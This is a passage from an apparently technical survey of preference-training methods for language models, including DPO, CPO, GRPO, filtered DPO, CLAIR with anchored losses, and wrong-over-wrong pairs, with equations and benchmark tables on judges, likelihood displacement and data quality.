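| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 | 2.4 → 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 12.6 → 11.2 |

A small model that did very badly on the benchmark thus helped a much better model that DPO on the same data could not improve. The Llama result is even more surprising, because DPO lowered the small model's own score, but transferring the change to the large model raised its score by nine points.

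Zhu and colleagues write that the large model amplifies what the small one learned, and that they can't explain why. Part of the amplification comes from the method itself, since $\gamma = 0.1$ multiplies the change by ten. When they trained the 7B model on its own change under DPO, $\gamma = 1$ gave 10.9, almost the same as DPO, and $\gamma = 0.1$ gave 15.3. But with the same judge, the change from the 1.5B model gave 27.7, so the multiplication accounts for only part of the gain.

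The improvement may lie more in the style of the answers than in their accuracy. For Qwen2 7B Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.7 to 47.0, but MMLU fell from 69.9 to 69.4 and GSM8K stayed at about 78, though TruthfulQA rose from 41.0 to 47.0. All the judges in these comparisons were models, and nobody checked whether people also preferred the new answers.

WSPO still needs preference pairs to train the small model, but the large model can improve even when it trains on worse text. When Zhu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's rejected answers instead of the preferred ones, Qwen2 7B Instruct's score from a second judge rose from 34.4 to 40.3. That is a little over half the gain from the preferred answers, which raised the score to 45.2.

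## Building pairs by comparing sampled answers

Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better, and SPIN always labels the reference answer as better. A developer who doesn't want to rely on either rule can collect several answers to each prompt, have a judge compare them, and train the model on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers. The candidates may include a reference answer, but the judge can rank it last. The developer then has to trust the judge instead of assuming that any particular answer is good.

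### Contrastive Preference Optimization

Xu and colleagues found in their audit that human reference translations often scored lower than a model's. Their training method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), compares three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one from GPT-4, and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they were about to train. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, the scorers from the audit, rate all three. The translation with the highest average score becomes the preferred answer, the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer, and the middle one is left out.

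This gave about 2,000 pairs for each of ten translation directions. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs that people had labelled, which made little difference. Human references make up only 17% to 27% of the data, depending on the language. This is presumably their share of the preferred translations alone.

The CPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

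The first term is the DPO loss without the frozen copy of the starting model. Leaving out the copy saves the memory and time needed to run a second model. The second term is the SFT loss on the preferred translation. It counteracts likelihood displacement because it grows whenever the preferred translation becomes less likely.

Like SFT, the imitation term reinforces any mistakes in the preferred translation. As the formula is written, this term is much stronger than the first, with a strength of 1 compared with at most $\beta$ (0.1 here). Programs often average the imitation term over the tokens of an answer, which would make the two more equal.

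The table gives average scores for five languages on the 2021 and 2022 test sets of the WMT competition. In the row marked "scrambled", the rejected answers were deliberately damaged copies of the preferred ones.

| Training of ALMA-13B-LoRA | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
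| SFT on the preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| CPO, scrambled rejected answers | 83.13 | 92.80 | 82.18 | 88.23 |
| *GPT-4, for comparison* | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

With its ordinary pairs, CPO beat both SFT and DPO in both directions. The 2024 comparison with GPT-4 is out of date because it used a model from late 2023, but the comparison between training methods still holds. Xu and colleagues also found that adding the imitation term to ordinary DPO improved it considerably, so CPO's advantage over DPO doesn't come only from dropping the frozen copy.

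The researchers used the same scorers to choose the training pairs and to grade these translations, so the model may have learned to produce translations that those particular scorers rate highly. To test this, they chose the pairs with KIWI-XXL alone. The XCOMET score for translation into English still rose to 88.82, nearly as high as before. But the two scorers belong to the same family and may share biases.

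A test with human raters is more convincing. Four bilingual speakers rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences into English without knowing which model had produced them. They scored the CPO model's translation higher for 37.5% of the sentences (about 150) and the original model's higher for 22.2% (about 89), with ties for the rest. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average rating was 5.16 out of 6 for the CPO model and 4.86 for the original.

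The results with scrambled rejected answers seem to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little. Xu and colleagues made the scrambled answers by randomly deleting words from each preferred translation, with a probability of 15%, and swapping some neighbouring words. The preferred answers stayed the same and the quality gap presumably grew, but the gain on KIWI-XXL for translation out of English shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5.

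The form of the loss may explain this result. In DPO, every pair's margin starts at zero because it measures change from the frozen copy. CPO has no frozen copy, so its margin starts at $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-probabilities. Before any training, a scrambled sentence is far less likely than the original. If its log-probability is 50 lower and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and the pair contributes almost nothing to training beyond the imitation term. This fits the scores with scrambled answers, which are closer to those of SFT than to those of CPO.

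If this is right, the experiment shows that rejected answers should contain mistakes the model might make, not that they must be good. Pan and colleagues took all their rejected answers from the ordinary output of models, so they didn't test anything like scrambled text.

### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

The candidates in CPO were mostly decent translations. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) studied the case where every candidate is wrong. They had models answer questions with known solutions, removed the correct answers, and built pairs from the rest.

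Wrong answers can differ in quality. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. Yao and colleagues chose four tasks that allow some measure of how wrong an answer is. They score route problems by the length of the route, puzzles called Knowledge Crosswords by how many of three blanks the model fills correctly, and short biographies by the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. For common-sense questions, another model estimates how plausible each answer is. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are imperfect, and a route's length doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it made sense.

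The measures depend on the known solutions, so a developer couldn't use them on a task that nobody can solve. Yao and colleagues therefore tried several ways to order the answers without the solutions:

- Consistency: sample ten answers and prefer the one that the model gives more often.
- Probability: prefer the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability.
- Pairwise judgement: ask a model which answer is less wrong. Asking again in the reverse order exposes verdicts that depend on the order, which the researchers then discard.
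- Scores: ask a model to grade each answer from 0 to 5, and keep only the pairs with the widest gaps.

They also tried preferring the longer answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with the tasks' own measures, where random choice would agree half the time.

| Method | Pairs kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | Widest half of gaps | 48.8% |
| Consistency | Widest half of gaps | 55.9% |
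| Probability under GPT-4o (its own answers only) | Widest half of gaps | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o's pairwise judgement | All | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o's pairwise judgement | Same verdict in both orders | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o's scores | Widest half of gaps | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o's scores | Widest tenth of gaps | 70.9% |

Even the best figure is modest, and it applies only to the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps between GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o often gave the same score to answers that were wrong to different degrees. It was also much worse at ranking its own answers, perhaps because a model can fail to recognize a mistake it has just made. On Knowledge Crosswords, in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, it ordered GPT-3.5's wrong answers correctly 83.5% of the time but its own only 40.0%.

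Labels of this quality can still be useful. At the start of DPO training, a correct label and a wrong one push the model equally hard in opposite directions. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct and the errors are random, the average push is

$$2q - 1$$

times what it would be with perfect labels. With $q = 0.709$ this is about 0.42, and with $q = 0.562$ it is about 0.12. The training signal is weaker, but it points the right way. If the judge makes the same kind of error again and again, for instance by favouring long answers, the errors don't cancel and the model learns the judge's bias.

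Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama3-8B on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs in each experiment. The next table gives the trained model's share of correct answers. In every column, the paired answers came from Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. "Scored pairs" are the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps between GPT-4o's scores, and "true order" means the tasks' own measures decided which wrong answer was better.

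| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong, scored pairs | Wrong over wrong, true order | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 55.5% | 56.5% | 58.1% | 78.7% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | 8.6% | – |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 26.8% |

Accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points on average with the scored pairs, although no training pair contained a correct answer. Nearly all of the gain came from biographies and route problems. The common sense task had about 40 test questions and the others about 60 each, so the small changes on the other two tasks are weak evidence of any effect.

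The wrong answers that remained also improved. Their average score on the tasks' own measures rose most, by 9.0 points out of 100, when Llama3-8B had written all the answers itself. Accuracy rose by 6.0 percentage points in that experiment, so the gains don't depend on copying text from GPT-4o, though they may still depend on GPT-4o's ability as a judge.

Using the true order of the answers raised accuracy by 4.9 points on average, less than using GPT-4o's fallible scores did. One likely reason is that the scored pairs all had wide gaps, while the true order also covered pairs in which both answers were almost equally wrong. Yao and colleagues found no significant relation between the accuracy of the labels and the gain in correct answers. Choosing pairs with a clear difference may have mattered more than getting every label right.

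The last column shows that the value of a correct preferred answer depends on the task. On Knowledge Crosswords, right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by 23 points, while wrong-over-wrong pairs barely raised it. On route problems, wrong-over-wrong pairs did at least as well as right-over-wrong pairs. The form of the answers may explain this difference, though four tasks are too few to confirm this. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and learning that one is less bad than another doesn't reveal the right one. A long written solution can improve in many small ways, and correct solutions share several of these improvements.

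When the researchers tested the trained models on two related tasks that weren't used in training, the wrong answers became less wrong by 11.8 points on average, but accuracy rose by only 0.2.

### Learning from a whole group of answers

CPO and wrong-over-wrong training both reduce a set of answers to pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the whole set. The model in training writes a group of $G$ answers to a prompt, and a program or a judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

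$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Leaving out the safeguards that limit the size of each step, training moves the model in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This raises the probability of answers that did better than the group's average and lowers that of the others.

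Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and a program finds that only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer's is $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, the four pushes add up to

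$$1.73\,g_1 - 0.58\,(g_2 + g_3 + g_4) \approx 0.58\,\bigl[(g_1 - g_2) + (g_1 - g_3) + (g_1 - g_4)\bigr]$$

Each difference on the right has the same form as the bracket in the DPO gradient. One correct answer among four therefore acts like three preference pairs, with the correct answer preferred in each. The model wrote that answer itself, so nobody had to supply a worked solution to imitate. The program may still need the correct final result to check the answer.

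If all four answers are wrong and get a reward of 0, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every answer. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all four answers are correct.

This limitation is serious for hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in about 92% of groups of eight, since $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. Even with 64 answers per group, every answer is wrong in about 53% of groups.

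A judge that gives partial credit can restore the training signal. If the four wrong answers earn 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, their advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the model learns to favour the least wrong answer over the most wrong one, as in wrong-over-wrong training.

Partial credit can also amplify noise in the judge's scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences, so rewards of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29 give the same advantages as rewards spread much further apart in the same proportions. If the judge's scores vary by 0.01 for no good reason, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as on a large, real difference. A right-or-wrong check doesn't have this problem, but it can't rank wrong answers.

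### An example with images

Methods of this kind also work for models that answer questions about images. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, started from public collections of images with questions and reference answers. Alibaba's Qwen2VL-7B and several models of similar or lower ability answered the questions. For some answers, the researchers blurred the image, added noise or resized it to make the models' mistakes more varied. Another copy of the model then revised some of the answers.

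A verifier, also based on Qwen2VL-7B, marked each answer as pass or fail. An answer passed only if it logically implied the reference, left out no important detail, didn't contradict the reference, and followed the instruction. The researchers paired answers that passed with answers that failed and ended up with 89,000 pairs.

The reference serves as an answer key, so the model doesn't have to copy its wording. The verifier can accept a full, helpful sentence even if the reference is just "yes". But the reference still has to be right, since a wrong one would make the verifier reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

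DPO on these pairs improved Qwen2VL-7B on all nine reported benchmarks. Its score rose from 50.0 to 54.3 on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model describes things that aren't in the image, and from 53.8 to 54.6 on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. The pairs also improved Qwen2.5VL-7B, a stronger model that hadn't written any of the answers, on all nine.

Two smaller experiments show that the choice of candidates affects the results. The original model averaged 68.1 over seven benchmarks. The first round of training raised this to 70.1, but only to 69.1 without the altered images. Wang and colleagues also found that showing the reference to the model that wrote the answers to the hardest questions lowered the final average from 70.5 to 69.8, and they noticed that the model sometimes imitated the reference. They got better results by showing the reference only to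 the model that criticised the answers.

Training LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, on all the pairs made it worse. After the researchers removed answers longer than 150 words, training on the rest improved it on most benchmarks. They suspect that the model can't detect the fine details that the long answers describe.

### When two answers are almost equal

A judge is least reliable when the answers are close in quality, and such pairs are common. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two answers equally in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many of the experiments on both sides of the dispute.

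Ties are a problem for a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model. If many judges compared two equally good answers, half would choose each one, and the average loss would be lowest at a margin of zero. But a dataset usually contains only one verdict per pair, and the loss for that verdict, $-\log \sigma(u)$, keeps falling as the margin $u$ grows. Training therefore widens the margin even though neither answer is better, and the model learns from incidental differences between them, such as a heading or a friendlier opening.

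One remedy is to discard pairs with close scores, as Yao and colleagues did. Besides losing data, this can hurt calibration. Training on their scored pairs produced the most correct answers, but training on pairwise judgements, which included closer cases, did more to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. They suggest that a model trained only on easy distinctions doesn't learn to recognise the hard ones.

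Nath and colleagues instead use GPT-4's scores to decide how to train on each pair. Their loss has three parts: imitation of the preferred answer, a comparison of the two answers, and a penalty that makes the rejected answer less likely. If both answers score at least 7 out of 10, only the imitation part applies. If both score below 4, only the penalty applies. The comparison applies when the two answers fall into different quality bands.

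This design doesn't compare two bad answers, even if one is clearly better, so it discards the signal that wrong-over-wrong training uses. It also requires the judge to assess how good each answer is, not only which of two is better. The researchers chose the weights for each case largely by intuition and had no budget for a full search, so the design isn't evidence that comparing bad answers is harmful.

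### What the judge rewards besides quality

Judges often make consistent errors by favouring longer answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the longer of two wrong answers was the less wrong one just under half the time, so length is not a good reason to prefer an answer on such tasks.

Clinicians, too, tended to choose the longer answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which more than 700 clinicians in 28 countries chose between two models' answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content, so each clinician's preference can be compared with that clinician's own view of the risks.

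Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their data support a narrower claim. In 5,168 comparisons with full scores, the clinician's scores for the preferred answer compare with those for the rejected one as follows:

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
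| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When two answers had different harmlessness scores, clinicians preferred the one they had scored as safer about 93% of the time. But the scores were often equal, and the preference then depended on something else. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety-related criteria. Two answers with equal scores can both be dangerous.

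The agreement may also be weaker than it appears, because a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, including safety. Having one group choose the answers and another score them would avoid this.

The researchers tried to predict the choice from different kinds of information to find out what else influenced it. Length, clarity and completeness predicted it slightly better (0.588) than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.551), on a measure where 0 is no better than guessing. The researchers call the first group surface features, but completeness is hardly superficial in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. All the information together scored only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal, and the small difference between them doesn't show that clinicians put style before safety.

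The comparison between models needs even more caution, because the models answered different questions and some got harder ones than others. The model that clinicians liked best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, received a negative harmlessness score 18.0% of the time, against 7.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place.

Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a clinician's preference when the same clinician scored the other answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They did this to rank models, but a developer could do the same with training pairs. It would change at most about 6% of the labels. Tied pairs would keep their labels, so training on them would still reinforce whatever the clinicians happened to like, and a developer needs a separate check that both answers in those pairs are safe.

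### The prompt limits the best answer

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the sampled answers, and these depend on the prompt. If someone wants to know why the Moon always shows the same side to the Earth but writes only "Explain the face", one answer may cover anatomy and another clocks, and probably none will address the Moon. *Instruction Quality Matters* tested the effect of prompt quality on 1,500 prompts from UltraFeedback. It sorted them by qualities such as clarity and completeness, had Llama3-8B answer each one several times, and scored the answers with a reward model. Poor prompts lowered the scores of both the best and the worst answers.

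A poor best answer limits what the model can learn from the pair, though sampling more answers can turn up a better one. A very bad worst answer makes the pair too easy to teach the model much. Some of the measured difference may also come from the scorer. A reward model trained only on comparisons within each prompt has no fixed scale across prompts, so its scores for answers to different prompts aren't strictly comparable.

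Training on improved prompts is a better test. The researchers took 32,000 prompts and had the model answer each one twice. If the lower-scoring answer fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. This cost about a quarter of a cent per prompt. The model then answered the new prompts, and the reward model chose the preferred answers.

With DPO, the rewritten prompts raised Llama3-8B's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 11.9 to 18.8, and Mistral-7B's from 13.0 to 14.6. Removing poor prompts instead of rewriting them lowered the Llama model's score to 9.0, perhaps because it left fewer pairs to train on. The human reviewers found that GPT-4o kept the original task in 88.4% of the rewritten prompts and changed what the user was asking for in the rest.

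Here too, the size of the gain depends on which reward model chooses the preferred answers. The original reward model was also used to select which prompts to rewrite. When a different one chose the answers, the gain for Llama3-8B shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. In a check on 30 examples, the original reward model's choice of the better answer matched the majority choice of three people 71.4% of the time, but with so few examples that figure could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. In another experiment, where the model trained repeatedly on its own new answers, rewriting the prompts raised the same score by less than one point.

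## Filtering, revising or discounting flawed preferred answers

Pan and colleagues want better preferred answers, while Geng and colleagues show that a model can improve without them. Several research groups in between accept that a flawed preferred answer can make a model worse, and they change the data or the loss to limit the damage. Their methods don't require flawless answers, but each requires something else that a developer may not have, such as a good reward model or a stronger model to revise answers.

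### When the preferred answer is worse than the model's own

In a simple example from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the preferred answer deserves 8 out of 10 and the rejected answer 6, but the model would normally write an answer worth 9. The label is correct, yet the model may get worse if training makes the preferred answer more likely.

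They think this happens often, because about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models that ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. But that ranking compares models rather than individual answers, and some of the weaker models' answers were probably better than what Llama would have written, as in Geng and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment.

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argue that a bad preferred answer does more harm than a good rejected one. Most prompts have many good answers, so making one of them less likely leaves plenty of others. But probabilities add up to 1, so making a poor answer more likely takes probability away from other answers.

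How much harm this does depends on which answers lose probability. Suppose a model gives the good Moon answer 50% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and the bad one 20%. The model improves if training moves 10 percentage points from the bad answer to the mediocre one, but gets worse if those points come from the good answer. The DPO loss for the mediocre-over-bad pair allows either result. Training can also do harm when the rejected answers are good. Geng and colleagues made a model worse by training it on pairs in which both answers came from much stronger models.

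### Likelihood displacement

Likelihood displacement lowers the probability of the preferred answer itself. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, DPO trains a model on a single prompt that asks for a one-word answer on whether it agrees with a statement. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". Training a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" much more likely.

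A toy model shows how this can happen. It represents each word by a single number for how negative the word is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". The model has an internal state, and shifting that state changes each word's score by the word's number times the shift. Training that favours "No" over "Never" shifts the state in the direction of the difference between their numbers, which is $2 - 3 = -1$. A shift of −1 multiplies each word's probability by $e$ raised to the change in its score, and the model then rescales the results to add up to 1.

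| Word | Number | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 2 | 80% | −2 | 22% |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | 15% | −3 | 2% |
| Yes | −2 | 5% | +2 | 76% |

Training makes "No" more than fourteen times as likely as "Never", up from about five times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.644, even though the model now usually outputs "Yes".

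Real models represent each word by thousands of numbers, so they can distinguish "No" from "Never" in other ways. But Razin and colleagues prove that the words that gain most are still those whose numbers line up with the difference between the preferred word and the rejected one. When those two words are similar, the difference may have little to do with what makes the preferred word right.

For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

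$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred answer, and $S_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The underlying proof unrealistically assumes that training can adjust each internal state directly, but the score also predicted displacement in practice. In groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, preferred answers lost more probability when the group's score was higher, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

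They then tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The preferred answers were mostly refusals, as intended, so poor preferred answers weren't the main problem in this case.

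Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rates instead. Adding an imitation term, as in CPO, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. But the filter discards a lot of data, and refusals fell again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs like the discarded ones may still contain useful information, even if a loss like DPO's can't use them safely. It proposes looking for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

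The size of the effect varies widely between models. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, ran DPO on Anthropic's HH data and measured the change in the preferred answers' log-probability. It fell by 11.9 for the small model Pythia-410M and by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers became more likely. A developer therefore has to check whether displacement is happening and whether it matters. Razin and colleagues think it is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

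### Filtered DPO

Morimura and colleagues remove pairs whose preferred answer is worse than what the model currently writes. Their method, filtered DPO, first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. Before each pass through the data, the language model writes a new answer to every prompt, and the reward model scores both the new answer and the preferred one. If the new answer scores higher, filtered DPO permanently removes the pair. DPO then trains on the remaining pairs, without using the new answers. As the model improves, preferred answers have to meet a higher standard to stay in the data.

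To test the filter, the researchers mixed equal numbers of low-quality and high-quality pairs. The preferred answer was the better of two samples from the model in the low-quality pairs, and the best of 16 in the high-quality pairs. A large public reward model judged the samples in place of humans. DPO on this mixture did worse than DPO on the high-quality pairs alone, but filtered DPO on the mixture did about as well as DPO on the high-quality pairs.

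If the model hasn't changed yet and the reward model makes no mistakes, a new answer beats the better of two samples one time in three, because each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best. It beats the best of 16 only one time in 17. After five checks, the filter would keep about 29% of the low-quality pairs and 76% of the high-quality ones.

The researchers also tried a more realistic mixture based on the HH dialogues. A quarter of the answers were original, and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote the rest. The table gives averages over three runs.

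| Data | Method | Score from the large reward model | GPT-4o's win rate against the model before DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 | 54.3% |
| Helpfulness | Filtered DPO | 1.94 | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 | 89.1% |
| Harmlessness | Filtered DPO | 3.20 | 94.4% |

The large reward model also labelled the generated pairs, so its scores may favour models trained on those pairs. Evaluation with GPT-4o, which was not used to choose the data, gave the same result. But the largest model tested was small even by 2024 standards.

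In a test with an even smaller model, ordinary RLHF did about as well on mixed data as on high-quality data. This may be because RLHF trains the language model on its own answers, so it never directly raises the probability of a poor preferred answer. But RLHF did no better than DPO overall.

Filtered DPO only works as well as its reward model, and the researchers expect specialised subjects such as law and mathematics to need their own reward models. Its filter also ignores the rejected answer, so it discards pairs that Geng and colleagues would keep. In one of their experiments, a model improved slightly by learning to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. A perfect filter would drop about half of those pairs at the first check, because a new answer from the same model is as likely to be better than the preferred answer as worse.

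### Revising the model's own answer

A developer can also improve a flawed answer. In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the model in training writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the preferred one. The two answers are meant to differ mainly in what makes the revision better, so that the model doesn't learn irrelevant differences in style or length.

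In their example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote at one point that only two were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about Paris's status as a culinary capital, which does not improve the answer.

The revisions generally aren't very small. Turning an original answer into its revision takes 1,108 single-character edits on average, compared with 1,258 for turning one of the model's own answers into another and 1,607 for turning one into a fresh answer from a stronger model.

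The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to test whether smaller differences help. The first contained the revisions. The second contained pairs of Llama's answers ranked by GPT-4 Turbo, and the third used UltraFeedback's existing answers from other models. In the fourth, a stronger model wrote the preferred answer and Llama wrote the rejected one. If only the quality of the preferred answer mattered, the fourth dataset should have worked about as well as the revisions.

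### Anchored Preference Optimization

The same paper introduces Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that control whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely. One version, APO-zero, is for preferred answers that are better than the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_l)$$

As in the DPO loss, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. Unlike in DPO, a large drop in the rejected answer's probability doesn't weaken the gradient that raises the preferred answer's probability.

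The other version, APO-down, is for preferred answers that are worse than the model's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_w) - \sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr)$$

Here the first term pushes the preferred answer down and the second widens the margin between it and the rejected answer. At the start of training, their effects on the preferred answer cancel, so they push down only the rejected answer. Once the rejected answer has fallen, the second term weakens and the preferred answer starts to fall too, though the loss still favours keeping it above the rejected one. In the 8-over-6 case, this moves a model that writes answers worth 9 away from both answers.

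The table shows the change in Llama's score on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45 before training. Each figure is an average over 18 copies of the model saved during a single training run.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over Llama's answer | −1.68 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| Llama's better answer over its worse one | +0.56 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
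| Existing UltraFeedback pairs | −0.74 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| Stronger model's fresh answer over Llama's | −6.94 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

Combining revisions with APO-zero worked best. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of the 18 copies, which the researchers picked using the test itself. The average gain on the August version of the test was 4.39 points.

The last row suggests that a good preferred answer is not enough. The stronger model's answers were presumably much better than Llama's, but all three losses made Llama worse. DPO also failed when Wiliński and colleagues used GPT-5.1's answers as the preferred ones for a small Qwen model. SFT on the same fresh answers worked better than the preference losses here, gaining 0.49 points.

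For the existing UltraFeedback pairs, the loss that lowers the probability of preferred answers worked best. This fits the estimate that most of those answers came from weaker models, and it means a fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't always a problem.

The evidence for the rule about which loss to use is less clear in other cases. The researchers recommend APO-zero for training on Llama's own ranked answers, but APO-down had the higher average on both the June and August versions of the test. Training on the revisions with ordinary DPO lowered the score by 1.68 points on the June version and raised it by 2.77 on the August version. On AlpacaEval 2, training on Llama's own ranked answers with APO-down raised the score by 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for training on the revisions with APO-zero.

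APO also applies one loss to an entire dataset. If 80% of the preferred answers are worse than the model's own, APO-down still pushes the other 20% the wrong way. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest scoring the answers with a reward model and choosing a loss for each pair, which would require the same kind of scorer as filtered DPO. CLAIR needs a model good enough to revise the answers, so it doesn't help a developer whose model is already the best available, unless people write the revisions.

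CLAIR seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to use clearly different answers. Part of the explanation may be that the number of edits between two texts is a poor measure of how similarly a model represents them. The choice of loss matters too. During DPO on the revisions, the likelihood of the preferred answers rose and then fell, while APO-zero kept it higher. Small revisions may therefore be useful only with a loss that prevents displacement.

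### Learning from bad answers

Annotators may recognise a harmful answer more reliably than an ideal one. Duan and colleagues, who found many harmful preferred answers in public dialogue data, discard the preferred answers and keep only the rejected ones. Simply making those less likely can ruin a model's other abilities, so their method, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), also trains on the model's own answers. With the settings they used, the loss is

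$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i - \Delta_l\Bigr)\right)$$

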